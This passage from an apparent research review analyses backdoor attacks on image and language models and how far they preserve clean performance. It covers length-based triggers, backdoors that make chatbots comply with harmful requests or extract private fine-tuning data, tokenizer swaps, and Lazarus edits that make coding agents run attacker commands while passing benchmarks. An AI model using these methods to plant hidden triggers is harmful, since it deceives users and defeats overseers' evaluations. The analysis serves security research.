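(1/(1 + λ)) × ordinary loss on clean and poisoned data + (λ/(1 + λ)) × anchoring loss on clean data

With λ = 2, a setting they illustrate, the anchoring loss gets two thirds of the weight.

The anchoring loss captures changes that accuracy can miss. In an invented example, the original model gives a review a score of 3.0 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative", and the backdoored model gives it 1.4 and 1.2. Both models answer "positive", so accuracy is the same, but a slight further disturbance could reverse the backdoored model's answer. The anchoring loss is 1.6² + 0.2² = 2.6, and reducing it during training moves the scores back toward their original gap.

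Zhang and colleagues report that anchoring improved consistency on three image tasks and two language tasks, especially for individual answers. They measured consistency in five ways, including the distance between the two models' probabilities and the correlation used in *Neural Network Surgery*.

They also derived an approximation for how far poisoning moves the weights of a model that clean training has already brought to a minimum of its error:

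δ ≈ −ηH⁻¹g*

Here η is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones, g* is the slope of the error on the poisoned examples, and H is the curvature of the error on clean data. The inverse of H is largest in directions where the clean error is nearly flat, so the weights tend to move where clean data hardly resist. Putting δ into the damage formula from the previous section gives an increase in clean error of

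½η² g*ᵀH⁻¹g*

By this approximation, halving the poisoning rate would reduce the damage to a quarter, provided that enough poison remained for the backdoor to work.

The calculation applies only to small changes, and "clean data" here means clean examples of the target task. A change to the weights that barely affects the loss on film reviews may greatly affect the loss on translation. Logit anchoring also protects only the kinds of input that the attacker includes in the clean data, so an attacker who wanted to preserve translation would have to anchor the model on translation examples too.

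### A trigger that ordinary inputs can contain

The trigger word "cf" has few side effects in film reviews partly because reviewers hardly ever write it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trigger that ordinary inputs can easily set off, because it depends only on their length in tokens. The target behaviour appears when the input reaches a certain length, falls within a range of lengths or has one exact length. The poisoned examples can be ordinary texts of the right length with changed labels, and as few as 90 were enough to plant a reliable backdoor.

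The attack is meant to leave behaviour unchanged on inputs that don't meet the length condition. Clean performance is measured only on those inputs, so it leaves out ordinary users who happen to submit a long text. Suppose a sentiment classifier is 90% accurate and 4% of its users' texts exceed the threshold. After the attack, it gives all the long texts the attacker's label, which is correct for half of them. Accuracy on the shorter texts is still 90%, so the attacker can claim that clean accuracy hasn't changed, but accuracy across all users has fallen to 88.4%.

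An exact length would affect fewer people by accident, but the model might still learn the condition imprecisely and misbehave on texts slightly shorter or longer than intended. Souly and colleagues' Pythia models similarly switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. A test set of short texts wouldn't reveal either problem.

### Recent reports of little or no loss

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report much smaller losses than Kandpal and colleagues found in their largest model. In *Bi-GRPO*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make chatbots comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger and refuse them otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 74.1% to 73.6%, whether or not the trigger was present. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score fell from 47.2% to 47.1% without the trigger and 46.3% with it.

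The chatbots' safety behaviour changed more than their knowledge, even without the trigger. The Llama model's share of unsafe answers rose from 1.1% to 12.1% on one set of harmful requests, and the Qwen model's fell from 22.6% to 0.6% on another. The training rewarded safe answers to requests without the trigger, so one would expect the share to fall. It also rewarded short answers, which may have made the chatbots too quick to refuse harmless requests, but MMLU doesn't test for that. The only comparison for the MMLU scores is with the original chatbots, so the Qwen model's half-point fall could come from the backdoor, from reinforcement learning in general or from chance.

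In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7b-chat to write more positively or negatively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They compared five methods, some triggered by words and others by the topic itself, at poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. The original model scored 46% on MMLU. None of the models with a positive bias scored higher, and the averages for the methods ranged from 41% to 46%.

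The backdoors barely worked, so the backdoored models are weak evidence that a working backdoor is harmless. Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme). The original model scored 0.13, and the most positive backdoored model scored 0.10.

Negative bias was easier to produce and gives a better test. Virtual Prompt Injection, which uses training answers written by GPT-4, was the most consistently effective method. Its two versions produced average negativity of 0.37 and 0.48, while the MMLU score stayed at 46%. This is the study's best evidence that an effective backdoor can leave general knowledge intact.

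Direct preference optimization (DPO) could be far more damaging. With a 5% poisoning rate, one DPO model's negativity about Biden reached 0.61, the highest in the study, but its MMLU score fell to 21%. Guessing would give about 25%, so some of its answers were probably in a form that the test couldn't score. In another version, Das and colleagues put the biased text after the model's usual answer instead of replacing it. This did less damage, with an MMLU score of 43%, but negativity reached only 0.22.

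Das and colleagues suggest that backdoor training may also have improved general ability in some models, because those models scored above the original model after a defence altered their output. The scores before the defence don't show an improvement. The models trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning averaged about 44%, two points below the original.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement. The attacker releases a public model with a backdoor that survives when a company fine-tunes the model on private data. A special instruction then makes the company's model reproduce the private questions it was trained on. In a realistic test, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word.

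The researchers compared their backdoored models with models that had ordinary fine-tuning, before any company trained them further. They used MMLU and AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The backdoored models in this table had supervised training:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, clean | AlpacaEval 2, backdoored | MMLU, clean | MMLU, backdoored |
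|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 33.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.1 | 47.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.4 | 9.4 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 18.7 | 24.4 | 60.4 | 61.4 |

AlpacaEval scores rose by an average of 4.2 points, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to obey the extraction instruction may have made the models better at following instructions in general. The gain can't depend on the instruction making sense, because a version that began with the meaningless string "abc ijk xyz" raised Qwen2.5-7B's score nearly as much, to 32.3. The additional training may itself have helped.

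### Separating the backdoor from the training

As explained earlier, a matched clean model makes it possible to divide a change in performance into two parts:

backdoored − original = (matched clean − original) + (backdoored − matched clean)

For example, if the original model scored 60, the matched clean model 52 and the backdoored model 51, task training would account for eight of the nine lost points and the backdoor for one.

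Comparing the backdoored model only with the original can exaggerate the backdoor's effect, but it can also hide the effect when the clean training data are useful. Suppose the original model scores 60, the matched clean model scores 64 because the training data are good, and the backdoored model scores 61. The backdoored model appears to have gained one point over the original, but training added four points and the backdoor removed three of them.

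Gains from fine-tuning are most likely to mask a backdoor's side effects on the target task, where attackers usually have clean examples to train on. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy rose in nine of the 12 models, and the average change across all 12 was a gain of 14 points. One model's accuracy at sorting questions went from 18% to 71%. A backdoor could have lowered that model's accuracy by several points and still left it far above its original score. The requirement that clean accuracy be no lower than the original model's is therefore easy to meet when the original is poor at the task.

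Attackers can also use broader data to hide damage to general ability. Zhang and colleagues mixed 5,000 general instruction examples into their backdoor training to avoid a drop in performance that might expose the attack. Das and colleagues attribute Virtual Prompt Injection's high MMLU scores to the quality of GPT-4's answers, but they didn't train a clean model on similar answers, so their explanation is untested.

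Masking by clean examples can't explain every good result, however. When Das and colleagues poisoned all the training examples, the models with a positive bias still scored 43% to 46% on MMLU with every method except DPO, where the scores ranged from 35% to 44%. Fine-tuning on opinions about one subject may not affect the knowledge that MMLU tests.

Few of these studies allow the backdoor's effect to be isolated:

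| Study | Comparison model | Can the backdoor's effect be isolated? |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Original pre-trained model | No |
| *Neural Network Surgery* | Original classifier | No |
| *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* | Original classifier | No |
| Ji and colleagues | Original chatbot | No |
| Das and colleagues | Original chatbot | No |
| *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* | Model with ordinary fine-tuning | Approximately |

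The problem is less serious in *Neural Network Surgery* than in Kandpal and colleagues' work because the original classifier had already learned the target task, so further clean training should have changed it less. That training would still have changed some answers, and the consistency scores include all of those changes as if the backdoor had caused them.

Even Zhang and colleagues' data-extraction study has an imperfect control. They trained the backdoored models on the general examples plus a set of extraction examples, so those models had more training data than the clean ones. A better control would be a clean model trained on the general examples plus the same number of harmless extra examples. Without that comparison, the rise in AlpacaEval scores could come from the backdoor, the extra training or both. Several training runs of each kind would also be needed to rule out chance.

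## Attacks that use no task-specific data

An attacker who uses no task-specific data may train the model on data unrelated to its task, train it on general text, or change it with almost no training. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's other abilities, but the experiments below suggest that avoiding task data does not by itself prevent this damage. Attacks with small side effects usually have some other way of keeping the model's ordinary outputs close to those of the original model.

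### Training on unrelated data

*A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks* (Lv, Yue and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who has a finished model but none of its original training or test data, as could happen with a model trained on patient records or financial transactions. The attack is called "data-free" because it doesn't use that data, but it still needs a substitute dataset, such as photographs of celebrities' faces for a model that recognizes animals and household objects.

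The attacker adds the trigger to some of the substitute images and trains the model to give them the target label. Lv and colleagues argue that whatever lies behind the trigger is just noise for this purpose, so a face works about as well as a frog. The danger is that a model trained to ignore everything except the trigger may forget the features it needs for ordinary images. To prevent this, they minimize the sum of two terms:

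Σ L(f′(x), f(x)) + λ Σ L(f′(x*), y_b)

Here f is the original model, f′ is the backdoored one, x is a substitute image, x* is a substitute image with the trigger and y_b is the target label. The first term is a preservation term that doesn't use correct labels. If the original model gave a face a high score for "hen", the backdoored model is trained to do the same. Logit anchoring, described in the previous section, applies the same idea to clean examples of the target task. The preservation term can work with faces presumably because the model processes faces and pictures of animals with many of the same weights, so holding the scores steady on thousands of faces limits how far those weights can drift.

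The number λ sets how much the backdoor counts. Lv and colleagues adjust it during training, raising it when the ordinary outputs are in better shape than the backdoor and lowering it when they are in worse shape. These are their results for classifiers:

| Target task | Substitute data | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (ImageNet), ViT | Celebrity faces | 80.56% | 80.22% | 100% |
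| Objects (ImageNet), VGG16 | Celebrity faces | 70.52% | 70.16% | 99.31% |
| German traffic signs | Everyday objects | 98.08% | 96.10% | 94.46% |
| Identifying people by face | Faces from another collection | 79.08% | 77.22% | 100% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | Other everyday objects | 90.38% | 89.37% | 99.71% |
| Film reviews | Sentences from the news | 83.55% | 81.70% | 100% |
| Predicting income | Records of forest cover | 80.62% | 80.65% | 98.19% |

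The average loss is about one percentage point. Lv and colleagues also attacked two models that don't classify. The similarity score of a model that reproduces images of clothing fell from 0.962 to 0.928, and the BLEU score of a model that captions photographs fell from 0.241 to 0.237. They report these losses as fractions of the original scores, 0.0349 and 0.0183.

Some of the substitute datasets are fairly similar to the real ones. Other people's faces closely match the data for a face-recognition task, and both CIFAR datasets contain small photographs of everyday things. The tests with forest records, news sentences and celebrity faces are more demanding.

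The ImageNet losses are also less certain than they appear in the table. Elsewhere in the paper, the 0.34-point loss for ViT is the result for substitute images made by joining four faces, while the loss with single faces is 0.82 points. In a third experiment, apparently with the same model and number of faces, the loss is 1.97 points. All three losses are small, but the differences between them are larger than the smallest loss.

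### What happens without the preservation term

Lv and colleagues compared their method with the *BadNets* approach, using the same poisoned faces and the same number of passes through the data. The *BadNets* attack succeeded at least 99.95% of the time in both ImageNet models, but their clean accuracy fell to 0.1%. The models had probably learned to label nearly every picture "hen", the target label, since doing so for every picture would score 0.1% with 1,000 classes.

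This is strong evidence that unrelated data can destroy a model's ordinary performance, but weaker evidence for the particular term Lv and colleagues designed. Faces have no correct ImageNet labels, so dropping the term also removed the only useful training on images without the trigger. Another way of keeping the outputs steady might have worked too.

Even with the term in place, clean accuracy depended on the balance between the two goals. When Lv and colleagues fixed λ at 1, it fell by 13.7 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on face recognition and 10.7 on traffic signs. The backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time.

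The attack reduced accuracy less when it used real task data. With 5,000 ImageNet images, the losses were 0.02 points for ViT and 0.05 for VGG16, compared with 0.82 and 0.65 with single faces. On CIFAR-10, Lv and colleagues compared their attack with an ordinary *BadNets* attack that used the original training data. Averaged over four trigger sizes, clean accuracy was 88.8% for the data-free attack and 88.9% for *BadNets*. The lack of task data weakened the backdoor more than it reduced clean accuracy. The smallest ordinary trigger worked 52% of the time without the original data and 95% of the time with it.

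Adding more backdoors reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.4% with one backdoor to 87.0% with two and 86.9% with three. The average attack success rate also dropped, to 56% with three backdoors.

Another attack in the study, TrojanNet, shows that testing only the main task can miss damage elsewhere. TrojanNet leaves the original weights unchanged and attaches a small extra network that detects the trigger. ImageNet accuracy fell by only 0.47 points. Lv and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the original and altered models' scores, which is 1 when the two sets of scores are proportional. It was 0.97 on ImageNet images but only 0.66 on celebrity faces, because the extra network wrongly detected the trigger in many faces. An ImageNet model would not normally be used to classify faces, but general-purpose models routinely receive unfamiliar inputs.

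Lv and colleagues tested only single-task models, so their results show that an attack using unrelated data can preserve clean accuracy on the main task, but not whether a language model would keep its ability to translate or write code.

### A substitute dataset too far from the task

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks image models that users adapt through visual prompt learning. The user leaves the downloaded model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image. The border adapts the model to a new task, using some of the model's old classes to represent the new ones. The backdoor works only when the image has both a learned border and the attacker's trigger.

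The attacker doesn't know which border the user will learn, so the method alternates between learning a border, as the user would, and training the model with that border in place. The training loss has three parts:

γ × loss on triggered images + β × loss on clean task images + α × loss on pre-training images

The second and third parts are meant to preserve ordinary performance. They require a dataset similar to the user's and a sample of the original pre-training data, in this case 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. BadBone is therefore not data-free, but it shows what can happen when an attacker guesses the user's task badly.

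With suitable data, the attack had a success rate of 98.66% on a ResNet50 model adapted to CIFAR-10, and Yang and colleagues report that the backdoored models kept good accuracy on both the original and the new task. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, in one case where the substitute dataset was very different from the user's task, the trigger still worked but the adapted model was close to useless at that task.

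Lv and colleagues' models still worked after training on unrelated data, so unrelated data alone can't explain this failure. One possible reason is that BadBone's clean loss terms use correct labels for the substitute and pre-training images, and neither set covers the user's task. Lv and colleagues instead trained their models to match all of the original model's scores, which carry more information about how it responds to an image. The tasks also differed, since Lv and colleagues had to preserve an existing ability, whereas Yang and colleagues had to preserve the model's capacity to learn a new task from a border of pixels. Repeating the failed case with a loss term for matching the original model's scores would help to separate these explanations.

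### Training on general text

Attackers who release a language model for others to fine-tune often can't know what tasks it will be used for. Two studies from 2021 avoided this problem by attacking the model's internal representations. A model such as BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, its representation, which reflects the token's meaning in context. To build a classifier, a user typically adds a small network, called a head, that converts the representation of a special marker at the start of the text into a label. An attacker who controls that representation can influence the label, whatever the task is.

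Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, trained models to produce a fixed representation, such as a list of ones, whenever the text contained the trigger. After a user fine-tunes the model, every triggered text gives the classification head the same input and gets the same label. The attacker can't choose that label in advance, so Shen and colleagues planted several triggers with different representations, hoping to reach different labels.

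They made two copies of the original model and froze one as a reference. For clean text, the loss is

Σ ‖Tᵢ − Tᵢ′‖²

where Tᵢ is the representation of token i in the copy under attack and Tᵢ′ is its representation in the reference. For text with the trigger, the same penalty applies to every token except the marker:

Σ ‖Tᵢ − Tᵢ′‖² (all other tokens) + ‖T₀ − V‖² (the marker)

V is the representation the attacker chose. Shen and colleagues warn that without the penalty on clean text, the marker's representation would become V for that text too. The head would then receive the same input for every film review, and the classifier could do no better than give them all the same answer. Lv and colleagues' ImageNet models failed in much the same way when nothing constrained their outputs.

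Keeping a model's representations of general text unchanged should protect its performance on many tasks at once, because fine-tuning for each task starts from those representations. Shen and colleagues claim that their backdoored model's outputs on clean text can't be distinguished from a normal model's. But this doesn't guarantee the same accuracy after fine-tuning, because users usually retrain all the weights, and two models with matching outputs can have different weights and so learn differently.

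*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) takes a simpler approach. BERT originally learned by predicting words hidden in ordinary text. *BadPre* continued this training on a mixture of clean sentences and sentences containing a trigger such as "cf". For the sentences with a trigger, it replaced the correct answer with a random word. The model learned to produce wrong representations when it encountered the trigger, but not any particular one. *BadPre* uses no frozen reference model, so only the continued training on clean text protects ordinary performance.

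Chen and colleagues tested ten kinds of downstream task and report that the trigger reduced performance by up to 100%. They also claim that the fine-tuned models kept their original function "completely". That is hard to accept as a general rule, because they report in a footnote that longer training on the poisoned data usually made the attack stronger but lowered clean accuracy on the users' tasks. The size of the loss therefore depends on when the attacker stops training, and they left the search for a better stopping rule to later work.

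Their standard for clean performance is that a downstream model built from the backdoored model should be competitive with one built from a clean model. Both therefore get the same fine-tuning, which removes the main problem with Kandpal and colleagues' comparison. A difference in performance could still come from the attacker's extra training on general text, so a matched clean model would need that training too, without the poison.

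Fine-tuning may also repair the damage an attack does to performance on the fine-tuning task. If an attack harms BERT's general language ability, fine-tuning on 25,000 labeled film reviews may be enough to restore its accuracy on film reviews. Testing the model on tasks with very few training examples would give a better idea of what the attack damaged.

### Changing the tokenizer

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without changing the model's weights, by altering the tokenizer. The tokenizer splits text into tokens and assigns each one a number, which the model uses to look up a starting representation. TFLexAttack (2023) plants its backdoor in the tokenizer, without training.

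Suppose an attacker swaps the numbers for "superb" and "dreadful". The model then processes "a superb film" as "a dreadful film" and answers "negative", although its weights have not changed.

The swap has no side effects on text that contains neither word, because the model receives the same numbers and applies the same weights. When either word appears, the error affects every task. For example, the model would translate a review that calls a hotel superb as one that calls it dreadful. If 3% of users' texts contain one of the two words, the swap could affect up to 3% of outputs, and a benchmark would reveal the change only if its questions used those words. Swapping tokens that stand for common parts of words would affect many more texts.

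The example needs neither a preservation term nor any data. The model keeps its ordinary behaviour because most inputs do not involve the altered entries, which are much like the unused corner pixel in Manoj and Blum's theory.

### Editing chosen weights

Changing the weights directly usually gives a less exact guarantee. Researchers developed methods for editing a model's knowledge, for instance to correct a fact, and some of these methods make what mathematicians call a rank-one change to a weight matrix W:

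W′ = W + uvᵀ

For an internal state x, the output changes by u(v · x). The editor wants v · x to be large when the prompt is about the chosen fact and close to zero otherwise. The edit has no effect at this layer if x is perpendicular to v, and a slight effect if the two overlap slightly, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

BadEdit (2024) applies this idea to backdoors, with the trigger taking the place of the fact. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe it as treating backdoor planting as knowledge editing. They also mention that in 2023 Mithril Security publicly demonstrated a rank-one edit that made the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J state a chosen falsehood. The edited model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

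The formula shows why an edit can have few side effects even with little training data. Keeping the edit small doesn't guarantee this, because even a rank-one edit can affect every input if v points in a direction that ordinary text uses heavily. Some later attacks therefore restrict the edit to directions that a sample of clean inputs doesn't use. This is also a form of preservation, but it covers only the kinds of input in the sample.

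### Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft describe an attack called Lazarus that changes fewer than ten neurons in a language model. Like the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted, it targets agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger appears in a user's request or in something the agent encounters while working, the model produces the attacker's command. Claude Code, an AI coding agent running the model Opus 4.5, discovered the main idea in February 2026. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

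The attack uses the last feed-forward layer, which in an 8-billion-parameter model contains more than 12,000 neurons. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the input, and an output vector. The layer adds up

Σ aₙ(h) wₙ

where h is the current internal state, aₙ is the activation of neuron n and wₙ is its output vector. Lazarus replaces the weights of neurons that have little influence on ordinary inputs, using roughly one neuron for each token of the command. The replacements should stay almost silent until the trigger appears and then push the model toward the next token of the command.

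Zeng and colleagues call a group of neurons dormant if switching it off barely changes the model's predictions. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In two of their three models, switching off 128 well-chosen neurons gave an average KL divergence below 0.001. By a standard inequality, that limits the average shift in probability to about 2.2 percentage points. These models evidently have spare capacity in their last feed-forward layer.

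Taking over a dormant neuron can still harm the model's general performance, because the new weights may respond to ordinary inputs. Suppose an edited neuron has an activation of 0.01 on ordinary text. If its output vector has length 1, the neuron adds a vector of length 0.01 to the model's internal state. If the attacker needs a length of 500 to make the model output the command, the same activation adds a vector of length 5.

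The first version of Lazarus calculates the new weights directly, and the second refines them with a few hundred training steps. The refinement penalizes changes in the model's predictions on ordinary inputs, activation of the edited neurons on those inputs, and any rise in the probability of the command at certain points where the trigger is absent. The table shows the average KL on ordinary inputs for both versions:

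| Model | Where the trigger appears | KL before refinement | KL after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | User's request | 0.2625 | 0.0011 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | During the task | 2.8211 | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | User's request | 0.0243 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | During the task | 0.2853 | 0.0024 |
| Gemma-4-31B | User's request | 0.1553 | 0.0017 |
| Gemma-4-31B | During the task | 0.0043 | 0.0000 |

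A KL of 2.82 is a very large change, meaning that the edited model gave the original model's choices about one seventeenth of their former probability on a geometric average. With longer recordings of the agent at work, the unrefined edit had a KL of 6.91, and refinement lowered it to 0.0018. Both versions changed the same few neurons, so the number of changed weights can't explain the difference. Losing the dormant neurons can't explain it either, since switching off many more of them had far less effect.

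None of the edited models produced the full command on ordinary test inputs, even when the KL divergence was 6.91. Checking only for the target behaviour on ordinary inputs would therefore not have revealed this damage.

### Benchmark scores after a Lazarus edit

Zeng and colleagues tested two refined versions of Qwen3.6-27B without the trigger. They used 30 problems per year from AIME, a mathematics competition, and 88 practical computer tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1.

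| Test | Original | Edited, trigger in request | Edited, trigger during task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2025, eight attempts | 76.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| AIME 2026, one attempt | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| AIME 2026, eight attempts | 83.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor "invisible to benchmarks". That is reasonable if it means a user would have trouble noticing the change. The Terminal-Bench scores correspond to 41 completed tasks for the original model and 37 for each edited model. If the original and an edited model had different outcomes on 10% of the tasks, the standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points, so the 4.5-point gap could be due to chance.

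The table doesn't show that the edit is harmless, though. The edited models scored lower than the original in nine of ten comparisons and the same in the other. The comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same original model, and if it scored high by chance, both edited models would look worse. But a real loss of a few points would explain the results just as well.

Small changes can also add up over a long answer. An average KL of 0.0021 per token would total about 13 over 6,000 tokens, the most the model could write in one step. The edited model could then easily reach a different answer from the original, though not necessarily a worse one.

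Another limitation is that both benchmarks, AIME and Terminal-Bench, cover the kinds of work that the refinement was designed to protect, because Zeng and colleagues took some of the ordinary examples for their edits from them. A further experiment suggests that protection weakens outside those examples. They trained one edit to work with agent programs that write commands in different formats. The KL on ordinary inputs was 0.0003 for two programs whose recordings they used in training, and 0.0173, more than 50 times as high, for a third whose format was absent from the training data. That is still a small shift, but tests of mathematics and terminal commands don't measure how much the edit affects translation or conversation.

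Lazarus also uses task data. Zeng and colleagues fitted it to recordings of agents at work, and the recordings with the trigger are examples of the target task. As few as 23 examples gave a 98.8% success rate on the Nemotron model, measured by whether the model predicted the command in recorded situations. But the KL on ordinary inputs was 0.018, compared with 0.0022 when they used 2,405 examples, so the extra data mainly helped preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. On Qwen, the extra data mainly strengthened the backdoor, and the KL was low with either amount of data.

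In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, a security executive at Exabeam, said the framing "gets ahead of the evidence". His criticism is fair regarding general ability. Microsoft claimed in its announcement that the altered agent passes all evaluations, but the published scores for ordinary performance come from one of the three models and two kinds of test.

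### What protects a model's other abilities

A backdoor attack can damage a model's general performance even if it uses no task-specific data. Lv and colleagues' ImageNet models collapsed when trained on unrelated faces without a loss term to preserve their normal behavior, and they lost the least accuracy when the attacker had real ImageNet images. Unrelated data such as faces or forest records can be as narrow as film reviews, and training a language model only on film reviews can damage its ability to translate. General text is a better choice because it uses more of a language model's abilities, but Chen and colleagues still saw clean accuracy fall when the poisoned training went on too long.

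Changing only a few weights doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general performance either. Unrefined Lazarus edits to a handful of neurons caused anything from almost no harm to severe damage, and the earlier experiments on BERT showed that the choice of weights can matter more than their number. The damage depends on whether ordinary inputs activate the change. A small edit can make it easier to prevent that activation, and swapping two rare tokens prevents it with no further effort.

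Of the measures for protecting general performance, explicitly penalizing changes in ordinary outputs or representations has the most support. Shen and colleagues, Lv and colleagues, and the refined version of Lazarus all use such penalties. But they may protect only inputs that resemble the examples used, and none of the comparisons described here fully isolates their effect. Lv and colleagues' failed *BadNets* version had no useful training on clean images, and the refined version of Lazarus added several penalties at once and also retrained the backdoor.

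Three comparisons would separate the explanations:

| Possible protection | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of task data | Task examples, general text or unrelated data | Adjustable weights, preservation term |
| Few changed weights | A handful of neurons or the whole model | Data, preservation term |
| Preservation term | Term present or absent | Data, adjustable weights, starting point, number of training steps |

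Each comparison should use backdoors that are about equally effective, and attacks that involve training also need a matched clean model. The tests should include abilities that are absent from the attacker's data. For Lazarus, the third comparison would take little compute, because it only requires repeating a few hundred training steps without the penalty on changed predictions.

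## Effects of the trigger outside the target task

A trigger can cause abnormal outputs in tasks unrelated to the attack, known as backdoor complications. Tests on inputs without the trigger can't reveal these complications. Penalties like the one Lv and colleagues used don't prevent them, because they hold the model's outputs steady only on inputs without the trigger. Training on poisoned film reviews teaches a model how to respond to a triggered film review, but not to a triggered news item or maths problem.

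The practical importance of these effects depends partly on how often ordinary inputs set off the backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports testing three backdoored language models on 5,000 general-purpose queries. One-word triggers accidentally set off the backdoor on 0.8% to 1.2% of the queries, and five-word combinations did so on 0.1%. At a 1% rate, a service that handles a million queries a day would have about 10,000 accidental activations daily.

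### Measuring backdoor complications

*The Ripple Effect* measures how a trigger affects unrelated tasks. The researchers used four pre-trained models (BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5) with 110 to 220 million parameters, and 16 text datasets. In the main experiments, they added a classification head to each model and trained all the weights on film reviews. In 1% of the reviews, they replaced the first word with "Trump", "Bolshevik" or "Twitter" and changed the label to the target label. They chose words that appear in ordinary text because an attacker might want to influence how a model treats a politician or a brand.

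They then removed the head, as an attacker might before publishing the model. To simulate a user with a different task, they attached a new head and trained it with the backdoored weights frozen. They ran the new classifier on test inputs, first unchanged and then with the trigger in place of the first word, and compared how often it gave each label.

Their measure was the KL divergence:

D = Σ P(label) × ln(P(label) ÷ Q(label))

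P is the share of triggered inputs that receive a label, and Q is the share of clean inputs that receive it. Suppose a classifier sorts tweets into "disaster" and "no disaster" and labels half the clean tweets each way. If it labels 90% of the triggered tweets "disaster", the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

If every triggered tweet gets the same label, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.693. With 14 equally common labels, giving every triggered input the same label produces a divergence of ln 14, or 2.64, so divergences from tasks with different numbers of labels aren't comparable.

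A low divergence also doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same. If the trigger reversed every answer about the tweets, half the tweets would still get each label, and the divergence would be zero. A high divergence is still good evidence that something has changed.

### 99.88% "Animal"

The most striking result came from DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The researchers had trained BERT to label film reviews containing "Trump" as negative. The DBPedia classifier built on this model labelled 6.09% of the clean entries "Animal", but 99.88% when "Trump" replaced the first word, a divergence of 2.79.

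The same backdoored model would have attracted little attention on film reviews. It classified 91.6% of clean reviews correctly, compared with 92.7% for a benign model, and the backdoor worked on 99.96% of reviews containing the trigger.

The size of the complication varied greatly with the model and the target label. These are the divergences on DBPedia with the trigger "Trump":

| Model | Target label "positive" | Target label "negative" |
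|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.96 | 2.79 |
| BART | 0.03 | 1.68 |
| GPT-2 | 1.59 | 2.63 |
| T5 | 0.35 | 3.80 |

Complications also appeared when the trigger was in the middle or at the end of the text, when the poisoned examples had random wrong labels instead of a single target label, and in larger models. A classifier built on the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT divided clean tweets about disasters evenly between two labels, but gave 98.8% of the triggered ones the same label. The researchers also planted a backdoor in an image classifier for everyday objects and reused the model to read digits. The trigger raised the share of images assigned to one digit from 4.2% to 42.9%.

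### Why so many inputs get the same label

In plots of the models' internal representations, triggered inputs formed clusters clearly separate from the clean ones. This suggests that backdoor training moves every triggered review to a region where the original head outputs "negative". The frozen weights would then move triggered encyclopedia entries to much the same region, so the new head would give them all the same label. Shen and colleagues designed their attack to produce this effect.

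The choice of label is harder to explain. In a second set of experiments, the target task was sorting news by topic. Backdoors with the target label "Business" mostly led BERT-based DBPedia classifiers to answer "Company", and those with "Sports" led to "Athlete". But "Sci/Tech" led to "Animal" and "World" to "Office Holder", and the researchers concluded that similarity of meaning isn't the root cause. Meaning probably plays some part, though, because world news is largely about politicians, and seven of the eight DBPedia classifiers, built on four different models, put nearly all triggered entries in "Office Holder" when the target label was "World".

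A trigger can act through only part of a model's internal representation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model in which a short Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Through the middle and later layers, the trigger's signal travels in directions separate from those the model uses to represent which language it is processing. This separation might reduce interference with other tasks, but the finding concerns only language.

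The frozen weights in *The Ripple Effect* may also make the complications larger than many users would see. Retraining the whole model changes how it represents the trigger, which could weaken the effect.

### The control that is missing

Replacing the first word of a text can change the output of a model without a backdoor, just as a sticker on a traffic sign can. A news item that begins with "Trump", for example, is more likely to be about politics. In CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, replacing the first word will often make a sentence ungrammatical, so a good classifier should label more of the altered sentences unacceptable. *The Ripple Effect* does not report testing a model without a backdoor on the same altered texts.

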